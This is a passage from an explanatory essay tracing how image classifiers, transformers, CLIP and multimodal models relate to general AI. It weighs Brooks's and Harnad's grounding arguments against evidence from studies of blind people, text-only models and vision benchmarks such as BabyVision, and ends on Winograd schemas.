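Two years later, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built it to translate sentences, and trained the larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The transformer kept residual connections, which run around every layer, and the step that sets negative sums to zero, but dropped sliding filters, the part of the classifier most specific to pictures.

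A filter combines only neighbouring positions, so a network needs a stack of layers before it can relate distant ones. Attention relates every position to every other in a single layer. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that pair. The scores then determine how much of each word's value to mix in:

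$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax is the same step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

In the sentence about pulling a pin out of a carrot, after which "it had a hole", suppose that keys have four entries and that the query for "it" scores 4 against "carrot" and 2 against "pin". Dividing the scores by 2, the square root of the number of entries, gives 2 and 1. If we ignore the other words, softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The new list for "it" is then 0.73 times the value for "carrot" plus 0.27 times the value for "pin", so later layers receive mostly information about the carrot. The model learns this link in training, which adjusts the model's weights that produce the queries,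 keys and values, without anyone programming it.

Formally, a language model is a classifier whose labels are a fixed list of words and word fragments. Its last layer works just like an image classifier's, with the same softmax and the same loss. ImageNet's contest had 1,000 labels, while the small language model that *GroundAnything* (2026) builds on has 151,669.

Next-word prediction still differed from image classification in two important ways. People had to label ImageNet by hand, but in ordinary text the right answer is the word that comes next, so almost anything written can serve as training data. The model also adds each word it predicts to its input before predicting another, so a model that can only choose from a fixed list can write an essay or a computer program. This weakens the most obvious argument that a classifier could never be general, which is that it only assigns labels.

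### Training on instructions and tasks

A network trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Engineers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, usually with the same kind of loss.

Reinforcement learning differs more from how classifiers are trained. The model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the steps in high-scoring answers more likely. In one version, people choose between pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their choices. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer or run the code.

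A classifier needs a correct label for every training picture, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge results, so a model can find solutions that nobody gave it. If a model solves a problem in two of ten attempts, training raises the probability of the steps in those two and lowers it for the other eight. If all ten fail, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show which steps to favour, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Training on next-word prediction produces such a model. Backpropagation still calculates the changes to the weights, as it does in classifiers.

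### How CLIP joined pictures to text

CLIP is the most direct link between classifiers and today's multimodal models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) trained it on captions because a fixed list of labels leaves out most of what a photograph shows. They first trained a network to write each picture's caption word for word, but it learned slowly because many different captions can suit one picture. A network trained only to pick the right caption from a batch learned to recognise ImageNet's categories roughly twelve times as efficiently.

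CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. The image encoder is either a residual network or a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. CLIP scales every list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products then gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

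Suppose a batch contains a cat picture and a dog picture with their captions, and the encoders give these lists:

- Cat picture: (0.8, 0.6)
- Dog picture: (0.6, 0.8)
- "A cat asleep on a chair": (1, 0)
- "A dog on a beach": (0, 1)

The cat picture has a similarity of 0.8 with the cat caption and 0.6 with the dog caption. CLIP multiplies similarities by a scale factor learned in training. If the factor is 10, the scores are 8 and 6, and softmax gives the cat caption a probability of 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. Training reduces the loss by moving the cat picture's list of numbers towards the cat caption's and away from the dog caption's. It also teaches CLIP to choose the right picture for each caption. In the real batches, each picture had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

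To add a label for salamanders, someone types "a photo of a salamander", and the text encoder returns, say, (−0.6, 0.8). Its similarity with the cat picture is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so CLIP gives the cat picture a probability of about 0.0003 of being a salamander. CLIP is still a classifier, but anyone can change its labels by typing, without further training. Radford and colleagues reported that it matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures.

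### How a multimodal model takes in a picture

CLIP can rank captions but can't write one. The usual solution, according to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), is to connect an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of this kind. With a picture 224 pixels high and wide, and patches of 14 pixels, the process would go like this:

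1. The program cuts the picture into 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each containing 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.
2. The image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding patches. Qwen3-VL's encoder started as SigLIP 2, a network that, like CLIP, learned from pictures and text.
3. The projector merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one list, as long as the lists that the language model uses for words. The 256 patches become 64 lists.
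4. The language model receives these 64 lists along with those for the words of a question, and predicts the answer one piece of text at a time.

Encoders like CLIP's have become a standard component of multimodal models, as *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes, so many of them contain a direct descendant of the image classifier. The encoder is often a small part of the model. In *GroundAnything*, it has about 401 million of the 4.8 billion weights, or 8%.

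Researchers disagree about how much the encoder depends on language. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) tried DINOv3, an encoder strong on purely visual tasks, but the combined model learned slowly. The report concluded that efficient training requires an encoder already matched to language. Other researchers want to do without the separate encoder, an approach *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) examines. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained a single transformer from scratch on text and pictures, but still used a ready-made encoder. The transformer did better when text and pictures had some layers of their own than when they shared everything.

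### What happened when classifiers grew

Researchers also enlarged classifiers while keeping them as classifiers, which tests the literal claim that a big enough classifier becomes general. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) built one with two billion weights that reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet with one guess per picture. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) built one eleven times as large and trained it on about four billion pictures with 30,000 possible labels. To compare networks of different sizes, they kept the trained weights fixed and fitted only a new last layer to ImageNet. They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual positions.

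| Weights | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 88.98% | 69.55% |
| 3.9 billion | 89.26% | 71.54% |
| 21.7 billion | 89.51% | 74.30% |

The last step multiplied the number of weights by more than five and raised ImageNet accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. Djolonga and colleagues acknowledge the diminishing returns. The gain was small partly because ImageNet leaves little room for improvement; accuracy on the harder ObjectNet pictures rose by almost three points.

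The largest network also came closer to people in relying on shape over texture. When the two conflicted, a version tuned on ImageNet had a shape share of 87%, not far below people's. The largest network had also learned something about distance, though its labels did not include distances. A weighted sum of its internal numbers predicted how far away things were in street scenes better than the same method did with the smaller networks.

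So a larger classifier has better perception, which counts against the view that classifiers learn nothing beyond their labels. But it still could not answer a question or write a sentence. Engineers had to train a new output layer or a second network for each new kind of task, whereas a language model can often switch tasks when the user types a different instruction. Size does not explain this difference, since competitive language models of modest size had a little over 10 billion weights at the time, as Djolonga and colleagues mention. The evidence is limited because nobody has trained a pure classifier as large as the largest language models, but it gives no reason to expect that a classifier fifty times larger could hold a conversation.

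### General ability from video

Next-word prediction made language models general, and predicting video might do the same for vision. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), using Veo 3, which generates short videos. They gave the model a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, then checked whether the eight-second video showed the task being completed.

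Across 18,384 videos, Veo 3 managed many tasks that nobody had trained it for, such as outlining objects, showing how things burn or float, and picking out which objects would fit in a backpack. In 5 × 5 mazes, it found a valid route at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Allowing ten attempts can make a weak solver look strong, though, because a model with a one-in-seven chance on each attempt would score about 79%.

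Specialised programs were still better at many of the tasks. Even with ten attempts, Veo 3 scored 0.77 at finding edges in pictures, while the best specialised system scored 0.90. Veo 3 could complete visual analogies involving a change of colour or size, but it did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations, which suggests a consistent mistake. It also failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

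A language model may account for some of Veo 3's success. The service that ran Veo 3 used one to rewrite instructions, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes and a few other important tasks from the picture alone. But when they gave it a small maze as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3.

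Like Brooks, Wiedemer and colleagues distinguish performance from competence, but they argue in the opposite direction: failure may hide an ability that a better instruction would bring out, so their scores are lower bounds. Their argument has some support, since the choice of instruction changed the success rate by 40 to 64 percentage points in a test of completing symmetrical patterns. Taken too far, though, this reasoning would prevent any failure from counting against a model.

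### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, is a prominent critic of the idea that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop and how actions will change it. He proposes that they learn it mostly by watching, without predicting every pixel as a video generator does.

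*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project with LeCun among the authors, predicts a list of numbers that summarises the missing part of a video instead of drawing it. The paper's reason is that the path of a moving ball is fairly predictable but the exact position of every leaf behind it is not, so a network that has to draw the leaves must model details nobody needs. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this move from drawing to summarising a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

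In training, the program hides patches of a clip. An encoder, again a vision transformer, processes the visible patches, and a second network predicts the lists for the hidden ones. The loss is the difference between those predictions and the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip. Without the copy, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving the same list for everything, and it would learn nothing useful.

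V-JEPA 2's training data included more than a million hours of internet video and the photographs in ImageNet. It used the photographs without their labels, repeating each one to make a motionless clip, and these clips made up a quarter of the samples. On a test of recognising movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% and SigLIP 2 scored 49.9%, while SigLIP 2 was better at naming the objects in ImageNet, by 88.0% to 85.1%. The two encoders had different training data, but the pattern suggests that models learn little about motion from still pictures and captions.

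Assran and colleagues then added less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. To choose an action, the program predicts the results of hundreds of possible movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The arm makes that movement and the program starts again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a system trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. A model that predicted by generating video took four minutes per action instead of 16 seconds and never completed the task.

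These results support LeCun's choice of what to predict, but they cover a few simple tasks and come from a project that set out to support that choice. The researchers had to give the program pictures of the intermediate steps, and they tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Long plans remained difficult because small prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. V-JEPA 2 also needed a language model to answer questions about videos. So far, learning from vision has given machines useful physical skills, but it has not produced general ability without help from text.

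The experiment also fits poorly with Brooks's view. He and LeCun both think that machines should learn from the physical world, but V-JEPA 2 learned almost everything by watching other people's recordings. It trained on about one hour of robot video for every 16,000 hours of those recordings.

### Whether shared parts make a path

The claim that extending the method behind classifiers would lead to general systems has held up much better than the claim about size. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a single language model now handles translation, question answering and summarising, each of which used to need its own program. The main extensions were residual connections, attention, next-word prediction and reinforcement learning on tasks. None of them required a robot body or a hand-written store of common sense. Tests are needed to establish how general the resulting systems are, but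 the systems are plainly less narrow than anything Brooks was describing.

A sceptic can object that sharing parts does not make one system a step towards another. Washing machines and electric cars both have electric motors, but improving washing machines does not bring us closer to electric cars. Brooks similarly regards language models as something new rather than as larger classifiers, and sees the transformer paper as the key to their success. If sharing weighted sums were enough to make one system a step towards another, the path to superintelligence would have begun by 1960, and the classifiers of 2012 would deserve no special attention.

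How closely two systems are related depends on where their shared parts came from and how much those parts do. Residual connections were developed to solve a problem with ImageNet classifiers, and "Attention Is All You Need" cites that research for the ones around every layer of the transformer. The image encoder in a multimodal model is often a classifier's network with different final layers. These ties are much closer than the tie between two machines that both have a motor. Attention, however, came from research on translation.

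Residual connections are the best example of what general-purpose models took from image classifiers, but researchers would probably have found something like them anyway. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", the paper that introduced them, mentions "highway networks", a design from the same year with similar shortcuts. Classifiers therefore look like a real step towards general models, but perhaps not a necessary one. Without them, language models might have come some years later and had more trouble with pictures.

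Brooks was right that better classification would not supply the missing inventions. He also expected them to be much harder than the mathematics that let a machine land on a branch, but the history supports this less well. A residual connection is a single addition, and attention can be written in one line. Simple ideas can be hard to find, but these took only a few years, so getting from a classifier to a far more general system was much easier than he thought.

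## Whether reasoning ability depends on seeing

Language models became general mostly by learning from text, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that words mean nothing to a program that has never perceived what they stand for. If thought depends on perception, people who have never seen should have trouble thinking about the visible world, and models trained only on text should have even more. On the same assumption, a multimodal model that makes gross mistakes about pictures should also reason badly.

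### Harnad's dictionary

Brooks's alien with a Korean dictionary closely resembles an example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) by the psychologist Stevan Harnad. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Learning it as a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with little more help than their first language and their considerable knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would be as stuck as Brooks's alien. Harnad thought that any program that handles symbols purely according to their shape is in the same position as the first-language learner.

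He also sketched a solution. A creature can tell two horses apart using copies of the patterns they cast on its senses. To recognise horses in general, it has to keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things like mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Once a few words have meanings of this kind, they can be used to define others, so someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can recognise a zebra from a description without having seen one before.

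Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features that connect names to sensory patterns, which is very close to what an image classifier does. In his scheme, language would be built on top of classifiers. Engineers have since worked in the opposite order, training large language models on text and then attaching image encoders to many of them.

The theory's predictions about a machine's behaviour are less clear. Harnad was asking whether symbols mean anything to the system itself, and he took his first example from Searle, who imagined a program that gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them. A strict reading of the theory is therefore compatible with any test result. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument was aimed only at symbolic AI, while Searle meant his to cover neural networks as well. But a language model trained only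 on text still learns about words from other words, so the dictionary comparison still raises a problem for it.

*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) distinguishes direct grounding, through senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. It also distinguishes a test of conversation alone from one that also requires a robot's ability to sense and move. Brooks's argument needs a stronger prediction than Harnad's: that a system without direct grounding will make mistakes that a system with senses avoids, and that these mistakes will extend beyond words like "red" to reasoning in general.

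### What people born blind know about appearance

The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes evidence that people blind from birth acquire concepts that strongly resemble those of sighted people, even for things that people typically learn about by looking. This counts against Aristotle's view, which many sighted people find plausible, that it is impossible to think without mental images.

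In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

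The mistakes led Kim and her colleagues to conclude that blind people largely infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped something like a bird. This reasoning helps less with colour, since little else about a flamingo suggests that it is pink, and colour was where blind people differed most from sighted people. If they mostly remembered descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, because sighted people find it the easiest of these properties to put into words.

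Even when blind people know an object's colour, they may make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation* also summarises an experiment by Connolly and others in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups.

Blind and sighted people also differ over which animals are alike. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared their judgements about pairs of birds or mammals, such as crow and dove, and pairs of places, such as swamp and bay. The groups agreed less about the animals than about the places. The blind participants did not necessarily know less. Sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on looks when they compare animals, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. Brain scans of the blind participants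 still showed distinct patterns of activity for living things.

In a related experiment, blind and sighted people represented words with silent gestures and listed the features of things. For "banana", both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people more often went on to mime eating it or to draw its outline in the air. According to *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, the groups differed most over animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features. People handle bananas, but most people know giraffes only by sight.

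None of these gaps prevents general intelligence. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, later held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on optics. But blind people can hear, touch and move around. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable" because people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them by touch. These studies therefore count against the idea that intelligence requires sight, but not against Brooks's view that it requires a body.

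### What text-only models know about the senses

A model trained only on text lacks touch and hearing as well as sight, but early experiments found that such models still pick up some perceptual structure. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Abdou and others that recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. The study compared how similar two colours look to people with how similar a language model's internal numbers are for their names.

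In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could connect direction words to small grids typed out as text. They showed a model a few examples labelled with a word such as "left", then tested whether it could apply related words, such as "right", to new grids. Small models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, often succeeded. It had apparently already learned how the words relate to one another, so a few examples were enough for it to connect several of them to the grid at once.

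*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison. It uses about 4,442 words that large groups of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measure qualities not directly about the senses, such as how exciting or concrete a thing is. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movement, such as how much they experience it by moving the torso. Xu and colleagues asked four models to estimate the ratings. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from pictures.

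People's ratings do not agree perfectly, so a model's agreement with people should be judged against how well people agree with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which Xu and colleagues found no good evidence that a model's agreement was lower.

| | Not about the senses (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
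| GPT-4 (text and pictures) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and pictures) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst where grounding theory predicts they would. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been hardest because people write about it less, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. Better text could help a text-only model improve if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

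The effect of training on images is harder to measure. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in the difference between Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of visual training, because the companies disclose little about how they train their models and the models in each pair differ in other ways.

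GPT-4's scores for taste suggest that it probably improved partly for reasons other than learning from pictures. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Pictures are unlikely to explain most of that improvement, because people's ratings of how much they taste a thing have almost no correlation with their ratings of how much they see it. Gemini had learned from pictures and video but was still 5.03 standard deviations below people on the same scale.

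The study also tested how well models judge people's associations, which is rather different from reasoning. A model can misjudge how much people associate flowers with the torso and still plan a garden competently. The ratings show that text-only models know less about sensing and moving than about most other things, but they don't show that this ignorance harms the models' thinking elsewhere.

*The Grounding Gap* is better evidence for a wider effect. It repeated, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. Earlier work had found that people often mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations even for abstract nouns. The models' answers differed considerably and consistently from people's. The paper also reports internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models, so the models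 have some of this information even though they answer differently.

But a model can list unusual properties for an abstract noun and still use that noun correctly in an argument. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that takes only text input, solved most of the problems on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. If its lack of perception harmed its reasoning in general, it should have done badly on the contest too.

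### Simple pictures that models get wrong

With multimodal models, researchers can test both how well a model sees and how well it reasons. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, created seven tasks that need almost no knowledge. In one, the model has to name the letter inside a red oval in the word "Subdermatoglyphic". In another, it has to count how many times two bent lines cross, which is always 0, 1 or 2.

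Four leading models averaged 58% over the seven tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues assumed that people would score 100%. When the researchers put more space between the shapes or letters, some models scored almost perfectly. These models could therefore recognise circles and letters, but not fine spatial detail when things were close together or overlapped.

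The researchers had suspected that the image encoder loses this detail, because it processes the picture without considering the question. They checked two small open models by training a single layer of weighted sums on the encoder's output. This layer answered two of the tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. So the encoder had kept the necessary detail, which suggests that these models erred because the language model failed to use it. However, the check covered only small models and two easy tasks, and a layer trained specially for a task may find information that is hard to use in any other way.

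BLINK, another test from 2024, used tasks that people can solve almost at a glance. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes several of them, such as judging the relative depth of points in a photograph. The jigsaw task, which requires matching colour, texture and shape across pieces, is fairly close to Brooks's question about collages. People scored 95.7% on BLINK, and leading models did far worse.

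Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, went further and looked for tasks that young children can do with little or no help from language. They started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and wrote 388 questions of 22 types. Three of the questions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro got wrong show what the test is like:

- A plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core are each connected to a coloured bin by a winding line, and the lines cross. Which bin does each thing go in? Gemini described the route of each line in words but switched to the wrong line at a crossing, so it exchanged the bins for the cup and the apple core.
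- An arrow points at a structure made of blocks. Which drawing shows the structure from that direction? Gemini worked out the heights of the columns one by one and chose the wrong drawing.
- A hexagonal pattern has a piece missing. Which of the pieces fits? Gemini described the "shoulder" of one piece and the "neck" of another, but missed the exact outline.

Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the full test. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On counting the blocks in a three-dimensional pile, some of them hidden, no model scored above 20.5%, while the adults scored 100%.

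Children took a shorter version with 20 questions. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The adults' scores are firmer evidence, because the comparison with children rests on few questions and on only 20 children at each age, all from one school.

Comparing these models to people with poor eyesight would also be misleading, because poor eyesight would be unlikely to produce such uneven scores on tasks that involve lines. On one task that involved following lines, Gemini scored 83.3% and several other models scored zero. On another, which required connecting things along lines, Gemini scored only 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%.

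Chen and colleagues think the main cause is that models turn shapes into words, which are too coarse for exact outlines and crossing lines. If so, a model that can draw its answer should do better. The researchers tested this by giving 280 of the questions to three image generators. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved any mazes, though Gemini had solved 30% of the mazes in words. The two versions had different questions and marking methods, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the result gives little support to the idea that words are the main obstacle.

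Scores rose slowly with model size. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model scored 14.6%, and a model with about 59 times as many weights scored 22.2%. Letting the largest model reason at length before answering added less than three percentage points.

### Strong mathematics and weak sight in one model

Models have improved much faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest of them. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* gives the figure as 97.6%, on a corrected set of 43 problems.

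A model's mathematics score alone does not show how well the model sees. Alibaba Cloud has published results for several models on BabyVision and on two other picture-based tests that look harder. MMMU has university-level questions in 30 subjects, and MathVision has mathematics problems with diagrams. All figures are percentages.

| | MMMU | MathVision | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 52.3 / 43.3 |
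| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2 | 86.6 | 49.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.6 | 74.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 14.2 |

(Alibaba Cloud gives two BabyVision scores for Qwen3.5, its own model.)

Claude solved three quarters of the problems on a mathematics test and one seventh of the puzzles from children's books, a combination no ordinary person has. Brooks warned against inferring general competence from one good performance, and the results in the table support his warning. The same caution applies to a poor performance, since anyone who had seen only Claude's BabyVision score would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

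The two abilities are partly related, though. The six models rank in the same order on MathVision and BabyVision if we use Qwen3.5's higher score. This may be because MathVision requires models to read diagrams, or because companies that train better models tend to improve all their abilities at once. Six models are too few to tell which. The order is different on MMMU, where GPT-5.2 comes second.

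Models can also score high on tests with pictures partly because some questions can be answered without the picture. Chen and colleagues mention that earlier researchers found a model could get 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures. Some of the gap between the columns may therefore reflect the difference between using knowledge and using sight, more than the difference between two ways of using sight.

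When a problem depends on a picture, good reasoning does not make up for misreading the picture. *BLINK-Twice* (2025) tested models on pictures that require careful observation as well as reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped somewhat, but the models still depended on their first interpretation of the picture. Similarly, a knowledgeable doctor given the wrong patient's X-ray can reason well and still reach unreliable conclusions.

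A system can also be good at recognising things without being able to reason. The classifier with 22 billion weights could label most household objects in odd positions, but it could not answer a question. Other systems are good at mathematics but fail at puzzles that a child can do by looking. This is strong evidence that engineers can develop much of one ability without the other. It is weaker evidence that reasoning needs no perception at all, since the models in the table all learned from pictures and recognise a great deal in them. Text-only models such as DeepSeek-R1 are better evidence for that claim.

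### Perception at second hand

Nearly all the text that language models learn from was written by people who can see, so even a text-only model depends on perception at second hand. If a model gives the right colour for a ripe tomato, that information originally came from someone who saw one. People born blind also learn what colour things are from sighted speakers.

But this means that a system can use the results of perception without perceiving anything itself. Whether machines can reach general intelligence through text depends on whether text already contains enough of what people learned by seeing, not on whether anyone needed to see in the first place. Harnad's zebra example shows how much a description can convey, but he assumed a reader who had seen horses and stripes, and a text-only model has seen neither. It can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, but it cannot pick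 out an orange thing until someone connects it to the world through a camera or some other means. The experiments with grids suggest that a model may need only a few examples to make that connection once it has learned how the words relate to one another.

The objection is stronger as a claim about limits, because people write down only part of what they perceive. A surgeon knows how hard she can pull on a thread before the tissue tears, but her written instructions probably leave out most of what she has learned by touch. The poor results on movement in the study by Xu and colleagues are what we would expect if models miss this kind of knowledge. Learning from text is also inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, while a child learns to talk in a few years from much less speech and a lot of looking and touching.

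Existing text also lacks observations that nobody has made yet. A model could not discover a new moon of Saturn by reading everything astronomers have written, unless the evidence was already in their records. Otherwise, it would need new data from a telescope, but the data could come as a table of numbers, so the model would not have to see the sky.

Mathematics depends less on perception than any other subject, because mathematicians can make a lot of progress without new observations. Astra's FrontierMath score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model with weak perception would do in biology or engineering.

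### Whether the failures are disappearing

Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to almost 100% in 14 months, so a low score on BabyVision shouldn't be treated as a lasting limit. Qwen3-VL scored 22.2% on BabyVision, and the lower of the two scores for its successor, Qwen3.5, is nearly twice as high. The best score in Alibaba Cloud's table is still more than 40 points below the adults' score.

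Newer models are harder to judge because their makers often emphasise other tests. Alibaba (2026) announced in August that Qwen3.8-Max ranked second in Vision Arena, where people vote for the model whose answers to questions about pictures they prefer. This ranking shows that users like the model's answers, but it doesn't test whether the model can follow a line through a crossing. OpenAI says that Astra leads at operating computers and web browsers. Doing so usually requires finding small buttons in a picture of the screen, so Astra's practical vision is probably fairly good.

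Some companies are also changing how models look at pictures. Meta's *Muse Spark* says that version 1.3 does its visual reasoning in an environment where it can run code. A model with such tools can enlarge part of a picture, measure a gap or count the pixels in a shape, and then look again. *BLINK-Twice* had recommended something similar because the models it tested went wrong by relying too much on a first impression.

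Even if models soon match adults on BabyVision, they will have become good at mathematics first, as Moravec's paradox suggests. If they catch up by running programs on the pixels, they will have solved the puzzles in a way no child does. That would probably be good enough for reading a circuit diagram, but less useful for Brooks's care robot, which has to notice at once that an old man is reaching for a chair that isn't there.

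## Tests of common sense and of learning in new situations

Noticing that an old man is about to sit where there is no chair takes common sense as well as eyesight. Common sense is hard to test in a program because nobody can list everything it contains, and a right answer to one question is little evidence that the program knows the rest. Davis and Marcus, for example, ask whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Someone who can answer that can also say what happens if the carrot is frozen or the pin is a drinking straw, so one question is enough to test a person. But a program might answer "the carrot" only because its training text mentioned holes near carrots more often than near pins.

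Brooks describes common sense as narrowing what is possible to what is plausible, and then to what is probable. His children used to tease him by defending possible but absurd explanations of events. An ordinary exam hardly tests this skill, because an examiner who offers a choice between the carrot and the pin has already done most of the narrowing.

A test can expose shallow answers by changing a question in a way that would not trouble anyone who understood it. Davis and Marcus tested Google Translate this way in about 2014. It could choose the right German verb for a working telephone in a short sentence, but when they put a few words between the noun and the verb, as in "The telephone on the desk is working", it used the verb for doing labour. Most of the tests in this section change questions in a similar way.

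### Winograd schemas

Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test with the change built in. His best-known example is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Only one word differs, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word scores 50% on average. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

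*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the schema writers tried to rule out other shortcuts. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills are never pregnant. They also rejected a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. Davis wrote most of the early schemas, at about three an hour. Some required knowledge about stacking sacks, and others about gratitude or how people behave at parties.

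At a competition in 2016, six programs tried to resolve the ambiguous pronouns in 60 problems, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones. On a standard set of 273 sentences, a language model from Kocijan's team got 72.5% right in May 2019, and one from another team got 90.1% that November.

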